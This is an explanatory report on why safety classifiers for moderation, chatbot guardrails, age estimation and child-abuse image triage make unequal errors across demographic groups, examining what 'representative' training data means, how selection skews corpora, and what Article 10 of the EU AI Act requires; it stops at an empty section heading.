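# Unrepresentative Training Data in Safety Classifiers and Unequal Error Rates Across Demographic Groups

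## What a safety classifier does and how its errors fall on groups

A safety classifier is a computer model that scores an item, such as a comment, a photograph or a chatbot request, for one kind of harm or risk. A service can use the score to block the item, report it or send it to a person for review. Social networks use classifiers to find hate speech and sexual imagery, and websites use them to estimate whether a visitor is under age. All classifiers make mistakes, which often affect some groups of people more than others. A common explanation is that developers gathered too few training examples from some groups, or unrepresentative ones, and that a more balanced collection would remove the difference. Whether this is right depends on how developers build a classifier, how they count its mistakes, and what it means for a mistake to fall on a group.

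### From examples to decisions

Work on a classifier usually starts with a collection of examples. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used a common one, about 86,000 English tweets from a dataset that another research team published in 2018. Such a collection is a curated corpus, meaning that an organisation chose and labelled the examples, and not a random sample of what people write. The labels come from annotators, who read each example and assign it to a category. Here they sorted tweets into hateful, abusive or neither, and saw only the text, without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation. Zhou and colleagues merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one category, toxic, which gave them 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets.

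They then trained RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English, to reproduce the labels. During training, the model repeatedly scores examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each score to bring the next one a little closer to the label. The finished model agreed with the labels on about 94 percent of the tweets in a separate test set from the same corpus. This figure measures agreement with the annotators, so if they wrongly marked a certain way of speaking as toxic, repeating their error counts as a correct answer.

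*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes how customers turn the services' scores into decisions. The customer submits a text and receives a score for each category of harm. The customer also sets a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags an item, and chooses what happens next. A platform can delete the item, add a warning, put it behind an age barrier, hide it in some countries or stop recommending it. Some customers have a moderator review the items, with the score as a guide, and some pass on only those that score close to the threshold. A small blog may delete whatever the system flags without review. Jigsaw, the Alphabet subsidiary that makes the widely used Perspective API, advises against full automation because its models make errors.

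Instead of training a dedicated classifier, researchers and platforms increasingly give a general-purpose language model written instructions. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models this way, asking each for a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a reason. Because this kind of classifier is not trained on a single labelled corpus, its errors are harder to trace to particular examples.

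Classifiers have five main uses. In platform moderation, they now make most removals. TikTok took down around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Chatbot developers use classifiers as filters, or guardrails, to check what users ask and what the model answers. Classifiers also clean training data, for instance by keeping unsafe inputs out of a language model's further training. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) names this use alongside moderation. When abuse imagery is triaged, classifiers can help decide which suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) a person should examine first. The volume is large, with Facebook, Instagram and Threads filing over 2 million reports of shared CSAM in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In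 age checks, software estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face, and the service can demand proof from anyone who appears too young.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can flag something harmless, which is a false positive, or miss something harmful, which is a false negative. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a classifier scores 10,000 comments by members of one group, and 200 of the comments are actually harmful.

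| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items the classifier flags, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, here 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. The base rate is the share of the group's items that are harmful, here 2 percent. A disparity is a difference between groups in a stated error measure, so finding one requires a second table for another group.

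The base rate strongly affects the share of flags that are mistaken. In the table, 490 of the 640 flags, about 77 percent, are mistakes. If 2,000 of the comments had been harmful instead of 200, the same two error rates would have produced 1,500 correct flags and 400 mistaken ones, so only 21 percent of the flags would have been wrong. Where harm is rare, most flags can be mistaken even though the classifier correctly passes 95 percent of harmless comments. Harm is often rarer than 2 percent. Meta puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent.

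EU law requires platforms to disclose the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission, but a percentage means little without its denominator. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports TikTok's statement that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions later proved accurate. The denominator is the flagged items, the 640 in the example, so the figure doesn't count harmful videos that the system missed. Meta's denominator is everything posted. It mistakenly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, which could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Neither company's figure is broken down by user group.

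Raising the threshold lets through more harmless items but also more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports figures for a filter in front of a chatbot. With the threshold at 0.50, the system answered 17 of 720 harmful requests and refused 27 of 250 harmless ones. The threshold mattered little for AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, because nearly all of them scored very high, and the system answered only 2. It answered 15 of the 200 requests in a more difficult set. Moving the threshold changes the outcome for items that score near it, so it most affects groups whose harmless items tend to score close to it.

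A classifier's error rates depend on the quality of its scores as well as on its threshold. On the same 50,000 public comments, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's Natural Language API flagged 58.4 percent of the harmless ones and missed 1.8 percent of the harmful ones, while Perspective flagged 3.3 percent and missed 20.9 percent. Changing the threshold would not have made the two services equal, because Perspective scored a random harmful comment above a random harmless one about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for Google's service. Half the comments in this test were harmful, so these error rates carry over to a real platform better than counts of flags would.

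### Four ways to belong to a group

A comment can be assigned to a demographic group only through a person, who may be its author, someone it depicts, someone it targets or the annotator who labeled it.

Whether a slur is offensive can depend on who writes it. Members of some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them and now use them among themselves to show solidarity. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities whether they would report posts containing such words if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the judgements about outside authors more closely than those about authors in the group. A friendly remark between members can therefore receive a score suited to an outsider's insult. The sample was small and participants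 often disagreed, so the study illustrates the problem more than it measures its size.

In age checks, the relevant demographic group is that of the person in the picture. The US standards institute NIST tests age-estimation software, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic disparities are shrinking among the newest algorithms. NIST uses "false positive" for a person under the age limit whose estimated age is above it. Here, a flag means "possibly under age", so the same error is a false negative.

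A classifier's error rate can also vary with the group a message targets. Wang and Song tested this without considering who wrote the messages. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with seven different groups. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the sentence when the group was trans people. A second model had a gap of 4.4 points.

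Annotators affect a classifier through the labels it is trained on. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used removal judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments to simulate moderation teams with different members. Teams that were 10 percent men eliminated 22.5 percent of the toxicity perceived by women, compared with 12 percent for teams that were 90 percent men. The simulated teams made decisions directly, without a trained classifier, but platforms also train classifiers on human judgements like these.

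Which of the four is used can change the conclusion about a classifier. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their model on only the third of the corpus whose tweets were hardest for an earlier model to classify. Compared with the original model, the false-positive rate fell from 10.2 to 6.3 percent on harmless tweets that merely mention a minority, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and from 16.8 to 13.7 percent on tweets in African American English. Among tweets by people who had stated their own race, the original model flagged 12.6 percent of those by Black authors and 7.2 percent of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. The new version flagged 11.7 and 6.4 percent, which raised the ratio to 1.84.

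An auditor would therefore find clear progress when sorting tweets by whom they mention, but almost none when sorting them by author. The comparison by author is less certain because nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity. The percentages are therefore rates of flagging, not false-positive rates, and Zhou and colleagues had to assume that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. The difference between the two groups barely changed, from 5.4 percentage points before to 5.3 after.

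### Who bears the errors

In moderation, false positives usually fall on authors who have done nothing wrong. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a New York Times report, describes a couple who teach English online to nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud, and a week later it rejected their appeal. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) adds that appeals often go to more AI. But a Meta spokesman said the company's newer AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10 percent more violations.

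A banned user can lose friends, memories and income, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre, an independent body that reviews disputes with social media platforms, had received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts by March 2026. It could judge fewer than 150 on their content because the platforms mostly did not supply the material. Being flagged has milder effects in other settings. An adult flagged by an age check has to produce a document, and a chatbot user with a harmless question gets a refusal. For this reason, *TRACE* (2026), a set of tests for chatbot guardrails, treats a high false-positive rate as a usability problem.

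A classifier that misses harmful content leaves the people it targets unprotected. Hartmann and colleagues note that people who read abuse of their own group on a platform may lose trust and leave. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up content that a user had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of them. The cases included attacks on Roma, migrants, LGBTQI+ people and religious minorities. When platforms had removed content as hate speech, the centre disagreed in 35 of 77 cases. Neither share is a classifier's error rate, because users chose which disputes to bring and people as well as software may have made the decisions.

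EFF, a digital rights organisation that has long criticised automated moderation, acknowledges that automation can spare human moderators from viewing some horrific material.

Sometimes both kinds of error affect the same group. Another EFF post cites internal Meta documents, according to which the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time, while hate speech often went undetected. The percentage is probably a share of deletions, not of all harmless Arabic posts. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern for LGBTQIA+ people: the commercial services flagged too much harmless content about them and missed much of the veiled hatred against them. A lower threshold would catch more of that hatred but delete more harmless posts, and a higher one would do the opposite, so reducing both errors requires more accurate scores.

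## What it means for a corpus to be representative, and of whom

Developers often try to make a classifier's scores more accurate by using a more representative corpus. But "representative" has several meanings, and a corpus can meet one without meeting another. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller traced the phrase "representative sampling" through everyday, scientific and statistical writing in four papers from 1979 and 1980. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, draw on that work and list meanings that include a miniature of the population, coverage of the population, a typical case and simple praise for the data. They conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone". Anyone who calls a corpus representative has to say in what respect and of whom.

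### Four senses of the word

In the oldest statistical sense, a corpus is representative if each group has the same share of it as of the target population, meaning the people or items the classifier is supposed to be right about. The Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed samples of this kind in 1895. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) measures representativeness as the distance between the two sets of shares, which is zero when they match. If the target population is 30 percent male and 70 percent young, a dataset that is 25 percent male and 60 percent young has a distance of 0.15, the sum of the two gaps (0.05 and 0.10).

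A corpus can match a population perfectly only on the traits that somebody chose to compare. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match a population on every trait and combination of traits. Twenty yes-or-no traits combine in more than a million ways, so a corpus of 86,000 tweets could not include an example of each combination.

Coverage depends on the number and variety of examples rather than on proportions. A corpus covers a group if it has enough examples for a model to learn what harmful and harmless items from that group look like. How many are enough depends on the material. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) discusses a Portuguese hate speech classifier. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, so Brazilian examples alone would mislead the classifier about Portugal. If Portugal also had ten times as many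 distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, a thorough collection might need ten times as many hateful examples from Portugal, although far more people live in Brazil. The paper covers test data, but the point also applies to training data.

A balanced corpus has the same number of examples from every group. Some machine learning researchers also call such a corpus representative. Balance is easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. Bergman and colleagues note that a developer could collect the same number of sentences from each Portuguese-speaking country and still end up with duplicates and bland material from Mozambique if varied examples from there were hard to find.

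The table shows how 10,000 examples would divide in an invented country where groups A, B and C make up 90, 9.5 and 0.5 percent of the population.

| Sense | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 9,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Coverage, if 1,000 examples are enough | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Balance | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,334 |

The table has no row for fitness for a stated purpose because counts cannot establish it. A corpus is representative in this sense if it is good enough for a particular job, such as training a classifier whose false-negative rates for the three groups lie within two percentage points of each other. A corpus can meet this standard without matching the population's proportions, and matching them does not guarantee that it will.

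Survey statisticians reached a similar position. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method, not the sample. Under the theory that grew from his work, researchers may sample groups at different rates if they know each item's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the sample. If one in 100 comments by group A enters the sample and one in 10 by group C, each A comment counts as 100 and each C comment as 10, and the estimates are correct on average. An organisation that builds a corpus from whatever data reached it rarely knows these probabilities, so it has no sound basis for the weights. Weights also cannot replace missing data. Bergman and colleagues compare a heavy weight to copying an example, which adds no variety.

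### Four candidates for the target population

Dataset builders often leave open whom or what a corpus should represent. Bergman and colleagues looked at 32 papers on datasets and benchmarks from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and found only three that explicitly considered groups of people when putting the data together. There are at least four candidates for whom or what a safety classifier's corpus should represent.

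The general public is the easiest population to measure, because a census gives its composition. It is a suitable reference for a classifier that nearly everyone will meet, such as an age check required by law across many websites. Most services have users who are not a cross-section of the country, so they usually need a different reference population.

A service's users are a closer match, but they are not always the people in its data. Bergman and colleagues give the example of software that reads X-rays, where the users are doctors and the images show patients. When police use a classifier to sort seized images, the images may show abused children. In an age check, the user is normally the person in the picture.

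A third possibility is that the corpus represents the stream of items the classifier will score. People who write a lot then count for more than people who write little or nothing, and the mix of items changes with slang, the news and what other filters remove first. Standard training methods assume that future items will resemble the training examples. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who thought this assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

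Finally, the target could be all real instances of the harm, including those nobody has reported. This is the population that matters to victims, and it is the hardest to describe because there are no records of undetected abuse.

Whether a corpus is representative can depend on the population it is compared with. A hypothetical group might make up 2 percent of the public and 6 percent of a service's users, write 10 percent of the service's comments and be the target of 30 percent of the hateful ones. If members of this group wrote 600 of the 10,000 comments in a corpus, the corpus would match the group's share of users, over-represent the group relative to the public and under-represent it relative to the service's comments. Comparing the corpus with the 30 percent figure would require counting the hateful comments aimed at the group, rather than the comments its members wrote.

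The error measures suggest what a corpus should represent. False positives arise only among harmless items, so the harmless part of a corpus should resemble the harmless items that the classifier will score. The harmful part should resemble real instances of the harm, as far as anyone can know them. Comparing the whole corpus with the census doesn't test whether either part meets its standard.

The corpus in the first row of the table matches the census shares, so it has 50 examples from group C. If a tenth of them are harmful, the classifier has five examples from which to learn what harm looks like in that group. An auditor who checks shares will find nothing wrong. A corpus ten times as large with the same shares would have 500 examples from group C and might serve the group much better. Calling the smaller corpus "unrepresentative" hides the fact that its problem is coverage.

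A corpus of confirmed abuse should match the victims rather than the general population. If four fifths of the victims of some offence were girls, a corpus with equal numbers of girls and boys would match the child population but misrepresent the victims. The corpus should also include extra examples from rare groups where coverage requires them. It should represent all victims, but a police collection of abuse imagery can contain only those whose images investigators have found. The classifier also needs harmless pictures, such as holiday photographs of children, and these should match what ordinary families take and share.

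### The common argument and the evidence it needs

The usual explanation of unequal errors can now be stated as four premises:

1. The corpus differs from the target population.
2. The classifier's behaviour depends on the composition of the corpus.
3. This dependence appears as higher error for under-represented groups.
4. Correcting the composition therefore removes the disparity.

Premise 4 needs its own evidence because it doesn't follow from the other three, although it is worded like a conclusion. The argument also becomes empty if "representative" means fit for purpose and the purpose includes equal error rates, because any corpus used to train a classifier with unequal error rates would then be unrepresentative by definition. Researchers can test the argument only if they describe the corpus by its contents, such as the share, number or variety of examples from each group.

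To show that a corpus differs from its target population, a researcher must first name that population and then measure the groups in both. This is difficult for text because most posts don't state who wrote them. High accuracy on held-out examples doesn't show that a corpus is representative. Zhou and colleagues reached 94 percent agreement on tweets from their own corpus, but the figure could have been just as high if that corpus had looked nothing like the rest of Twitter.

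A sample can also differ in composition from the population without producing a wrong answer. *Representation*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the poll that the American magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 presidential election. Its list of 10 million people came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The gap between the list and the population skewed the result because people on the list tended to vote differently from those missing from it. Chasalow and Levy mention that a deliberately selective sample can work well, as when the average length of people's right arms is estimated from those whose left arms are closest to the average.

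To test directly whether a classifier's errors depend on the mix of groups in its training corpus, researchers can train the same model on several corpora that differ in that mix but are equal in size and labelled in the same way. Otherwise, a difference in errors might come from the quantity of data, the labels or the model. They also need to test every version on the same items. Because training involves chance, they have to repeat each run and check that the difference in errors between corpora is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

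Even if error rates clearly depend on representation, they could move in the opposite direction from the one premise 3 requires. The evidence must include both error rates for each group and show that a group's errors fall as its representation improves, which they may not. For example, if most of the training comments that mention Muslims are hateful, adding more hateful ones could raise the false-positive rate for harmless comments about Muslims. The group would then be harmed by having too many examples of one kind.

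To test premise 4, someone has to correct the corpus, retrain the classifier and check on independent data that the gap has closed, and not merely because the better-served group now has more errors. Borza and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that divides unfairness into three parts, each with its own remedy. A model may be too simple and need more capacity. It may have seen too few examples from the disadvantaged group and need more of them. Or its inputs may lack necessary information, so the developer has to collect other features. Changing the mix of groups addresses only the shortage of examples.

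The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 and recruited almost exclusively white participants until 1994. Borza and colleagues recount that its formula for predicting heart disease risk was inaccurate for other populations. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from racially diverse groups, the predictions became about equally good across races. This case supports the whole argument, but only for one formula with few inputs and an outcome that doctors can verify, so it doesn't establish a general rule. In their own experiments, Borza and colleagues found that training sets closer to the target shares often produced less fair classifiers.

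### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data's statistical properties must suit the people or groups in relation to whom the system will be used. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them. This use of "representative" comes closest to fitness for purpose. The Act sets no minimum number or share for any group, and representativeness is judged against the people the system affects rather than the census.

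Most safety classifiers probably fall outside the article, because it applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment and law enforcement. Annex III does not list moderating online posts or filtering chatbot requests.

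According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 leave age assurance outside the high-risk category for sorting people by biometrics, even though estimating age from a face involves biometric data. The category covers only sensitive or protected traits, and the draft guidelines do not count age or gender among them. This exclusion depends on the legal status of the trait, so it does not indicate whether the errors are equal across groups.

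Whether software that analyses abuse imagery counts as high-risk depends on its task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that compares faces and tattoos in CSAM with a database of suspects as remote biometric identification, which would make it high-risk. Software that sorts seized files by whether a child appears in them does not fall into that category, but it might still qualify as high-risk under the separate heading for law enforcement, for instance if police used it to evaluate the reliability of evidence. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

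None of these data requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It kept the phrase "sufficiently representative". Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore buy a face-matching system in 2027 and run it for more than two years before Article 10 applied to its training data.

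Since 2 December 2026, the same amendments have also banned AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Providers of general-purpose image generators that could foreseeably produce such material need adequate safeguards, and the regulation's preamble lists content classification and filtering as options. The test is whether the safeguards work, and it doesn't cover the make-up of the corpus used to build them.

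The other change now allows providers of systems that are not high-risk, such as moderation classifiers, to process sensitive personal data, for example on ethnicity or religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies need such data to compare groups. Providers must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The provision states that it does not oblige them to look for disparities.

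## How one organisation's collection comes to differ from the population

The first premise of the common argument is that the corpus differs from the target population. Some difference is almost certain, because an item must pass several filters before a classifier can learn from it. Someone must notice and report it, or police must seize the device that holds it. It must break the law or the rules the collecting organisation applies, and if it is text, staff must be able to read the language. A keyword search or an older detector often picks the candidates. Partners then decide what to share, and reviewers decide what to keep. At each step, one group's items can get through more easily than another's.

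### The arithmetic of selection

Two numbers determine a group's share of the corpus: its true share of the target population, p, and its inclusion probability, π.

corpus share = (p × π) ÷ (sum of p × π over all groups)

Suppose that 30 percent of all harmful items target one group, and that these items enter the corpus at one fifth the rate of other harmful items.

| | True share (p) | Inclusion probability (π) | p × π | Corpus share |
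|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 7.9% |
| Everyone else | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 92.1% |

The group makes up 0.006 ÷ 0.076, or about 8 percent, of the harmful part of the corpus. That would be 66 of 836 harmful items, instead of 251.

Only the ratio between the inclusion probabilities affects the shares, so collecting more material in the same way would leave the group at 8 percent.

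A ratio of one fifth can result from smaller differences at several stages, because they multiply. If the group's items pass through reporting, seizure and labelling at 60 percent of the rate for everyone else's at each stage, the combined ratio is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

A group's share of the harm can't be calculated from its share of the corpus without outside information. A group that makes up 8 percent of the corpus might suffer 30 percent of the harm and be badly under-collected, or it might suffer 8 percent and have its items collected at the same rate as everyone else's. The formula also doesn't account for which of a group's items are collected. If people report only the crudest abuse of a group, its share of the corpus can be correct while the veiled abuse is missing.

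### Who files the reports

In the United States, online services send reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The law requires services to report what they become aware of but not to search for it, so the number of reports depends partly on how hard each service looks. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) found that Meta had filed more than 84 percent of all reports in every year since 2019. Sixteen of almost 250 reporting organisations accounted for over 97 percent. Apple filed 267 reports in 2023, and the company that runs the largest server of the social network Mastodon, with about 240,000 active users, filed 16.

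These companies also reach some countries much better than others. None of the social media platforms in Grimm's study are accessible from China. India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and other countries restrict at least some American services. A child whose images circulate on a service that doesn't scan, or in a country these companies barely reach, is less likely to appear in NCMEC's intake. Report counts alone don't show which ethnic groups are underrepresented as a result.

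Some of this intake becomes training data. Thorn (2024), an American nonprofit that makes detection software for platforms, says it trained its CSAM classifier on confirmed abuse data and "in part" on data from the CyberTipline. Using confirmed data makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out material that nobody has reported or confirmed. The announcement gives no error rates by demographic group, so a platform could not tell from it whether the classifier works equally well for all children.

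One company can abruptly change the mix of reports an organisation receives. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked on its reporting form, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and the press described a flood of AI-generated abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays Bloomberg's later finding that Amazon had filed 380,000 of these reports after scanning the training data for its AI models for matches with known CSAM. Amazon said that none of them concerned AI-generated material. It had also deliberately used a loose matching threshold, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives.

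An estimate of the amount of AI-generated material based on the ticked boxes would have been wrong by a factor of at least four. The reports could not have distorted a training corpus directly, because Amazon included neither the files nor their digital fingerprints. They were also a small part of NCMEC's total intake, which Thorn puts at more than 36 million reports for 2023. But a demographic count could be distorted in the same way. If a service popular in one country starts scanning its files, that country's share of the reports will jump even if the amount of abuse there hasn't changed.

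An existing classifier that selects items for labelling can also pass its errors on to the next corpus. Suppose it finds 60 percent of the harmful items that target one group and 90 percent of all other harmful items, and reviewers label only what it flags. If 30 percent of all harmful items target that group, only 22 percent of the harmful examples in the new corpus will. Reviewers never label the items the classifier missed, which are probably the difficult ones.

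### What police seize: the Brazilian benchmark

The Brazilian Federal Police hold the Region-based Annotated Child Pornography Dataset (RCPD), one of the few collections of abuse imagery whose composition researchers have described in detail. *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces* (Macedo Neto, 2019) reports that the police gathered and labelled the abuse images themselves, and that the dataset was meant as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing classifiers. Of its 2,138 images, 508 show no people and are used to measure false positives.

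By the usual rule, 836 of the images count as CSAM. The rule combines labels for sexual content with perceived age, and treats only people who appear to be 13 or younger as children, although the age of majority in Brazil is 18. Victims aged 14 to 17 are therefore left out of the harmful examples unless a younger child is in the same image. Some of them may be among the examples that count as adult pornography. Collecting more images would not correct this exclusion, because it results from the definition.

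In *Seeing without Looking*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) studied the benchmark without viewing it, by having a police expert run their software on the images and return only aggregate statistics. Most of the people in the dataset were white children under 15. Yet a 2019 report by Brazil's national human rights ombudsman found that the most frequently reported victims of child sexual abuse were black and brown girls aged 8 to 14. The two sources agree on sex and roughly on age, so they differ mainly on race.

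One explanation from forensic experts is that most of the CSAM that police seize in Brazil appears to be foreign. As a hypothetical example, if 80 percent of seized images came from abroad, and black or brown children appeared in 5 percent of the foreign images and 60 percent of the Brazilian ones, they would appear in 16 percent of all seized images. Even a random sample of seizures would then have a very different racial makeup from the reported victims.

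The ombudsman's report covers reported abuse, mostly involving physical contact, while the benchmark covers images that people collected or shared. Whether RCPD is unrepresentative therefore depends on what the classifier is used for. A corpus of mostly foreign images might be about right for sorting the contents of seized devices, but for finding Brazilian children whom nobody has yet identified, it could contain very few examples of the children most at risk. The difference may also arise because abuse of black and brown children is recorded less often, or because police find the recordings less often, and the benchmark's shares can't separate these possibilities.

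The racial composition is itself uncertain. Police usually don't know who the children are, so the ethnicity labels record how a person looked to the labeller. Laranjeira and colleagues doubt that race can be classified from appearance at all in a country as mixed as Brazil. As a second measure they used the individual typology angle, which software calculates from the lightness (L) and yellowness (b) of the skin in an image:

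angle = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b) × 180 ÷ π

A larger angle means lighter skin. A patch of skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of 53 degrees. If poorer lighting lowers L to 60, the same person's angle falls to 34 degrees. The team measured faces, but more than 170 images of children in the benchmark show no face. They state that the angle can't be used to classify ethnicity effectively. Still, the angles showed the same overall skew as the labels, so light-skinned people probably do predominate, though nobody can give a reliable percentage for each group.

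The skew also does not prove that any classifier makes more errors on black and brown children. Laranjeira and colleagues measured who is in the benchmark, and warn only that a single accuracy figure may hide differences between groups. Such single figures are common. In *Classifying by Proxy*, for example, Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report a balanced accuracy of 91.9 percent on RCPD, which averages the share of CSAM and the share of other images that their system classified correctly. They split the benchmark into training, validation and test sets, so its composition now affects what a classifier learns as well as how researchers grade it.

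Material entered a Polish hotline's corpus by a different route, mainly through reports from internet users. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) reports that 45 percent of the people marked in the corpus's images were girls, 3 percent were boys and the rest were adults, so girls made up about 94 percent of the minors. UNICEF estimates cited by Ernesto and colleagues suggest that around 20 percent of girls and 14 percent of boys worldwide experience sexual violence of some kind. If those figures described the target population, a boy in that population would be roughly a tenth as likely as a girl to appear in the corpus.

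That ratio reflects every step from the abuse to the corpus, including whether anyone made an image and whether anyone shared it. Much of the gap may have arisen before the hotline received anything. The UNICEF figures also include abuse that leaves no images, and one child can appear in many pictures. If the abuse images in circulation do show far more girls than boys, the corpus matches them, and its problem is that it contains too few images of boys.

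The hotline's harmless images are not a random sample either, because people report what looks suspicious to them. In the fully annotated part of the corpus, 1,206 of the 2,770 images counted as neutral were borderline. Preliminary models wrongly flagged some everyday photographs from a public dataset, and Gutfeter and colleagues concluded that the training set needed more neutral images. A classifier that a service runs on family photographs would mostly process pictures that people don't report to a hotline.

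### One legal holder and few outside checks

In many countries it is a crime for anyone, including researchers, to possess CSAM. The Brazilian Federal Police therefore keep RCPD on their own systems. *CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers send in their software, and officers run it and return only the results. Classifiers trained on such images can leak information about them, so Ernesto and colleagues argue that developers should not release these models either. Outsiders therefore cannot count the demographic groups in the corpus or test the finished classifier on other material. This secrecy protects victims, but it usually means that only the organisation that selected the images can check the selection.

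Caetano and colleagues list 13 datasets that contain real abuse imagery, only two of which have appeared in more than one study. The Brazilian Federal Police supplied four of the datasets. All the named sources are in Brazil, Europe, Australia or the United States, though the images may show children from anywhere.

A large number of images can also come from very few sources. One dataset consists of 58,974 images from a single seized hard disk, and another has more than 100,000 images from 13 cases. The disk reflects what one person, or a few, chose to keep. Adding more files from it would enlarge the dataset but give a classifier little information about other offenders' collections or the children who appear in them.

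The systematic review *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets* found that researchers in this field concentrate on how well their algorithms perform and neglect the diversity, documentation and fairness of the data. Access rules partly explain this neglect. Caetano and colleagues point out that researchers don't know key facts about many of the datasets they use and have little say in how police prepare the data. Labelling also takes time from staff whose work is already distressing, and reviewers at hotlines and police forces don't always agree on the labels.

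Some authorities go further and forbid training altogether. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British government prohibits training on its national Child Abuse Image Database, even when police handle the data. Many researchers therefore train on legal substitutes, such as adult pornography and photographs labelled with age, and use abuse imagery only for the final test. These substitutes also differ from the target population, but in a different way. In an earlier Brazilian experiment that Caetano and colleagues cite, a widely used pornography detector reached 77.5 percent accuracy on abuse imagery, while a model trained on such imagery reached 85.5 percent. These figures are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether substitutes serve some groups worse than others.

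Aggregate statistics like those Laranjeira and colleagues published let outsiders examine these corpora without seeing any images. Caetano and colleagues instead described each of the 1,630 RCPD images with people in them using diagrams of body posture and lists of objects and how they relate, and released these descriptions. Outsiders can train and compare classifiers on them. But the descriptions don't include skin tone, so they are little help in checking whether a classifier works equally well across ethnic groups.

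### How search terms choose the text

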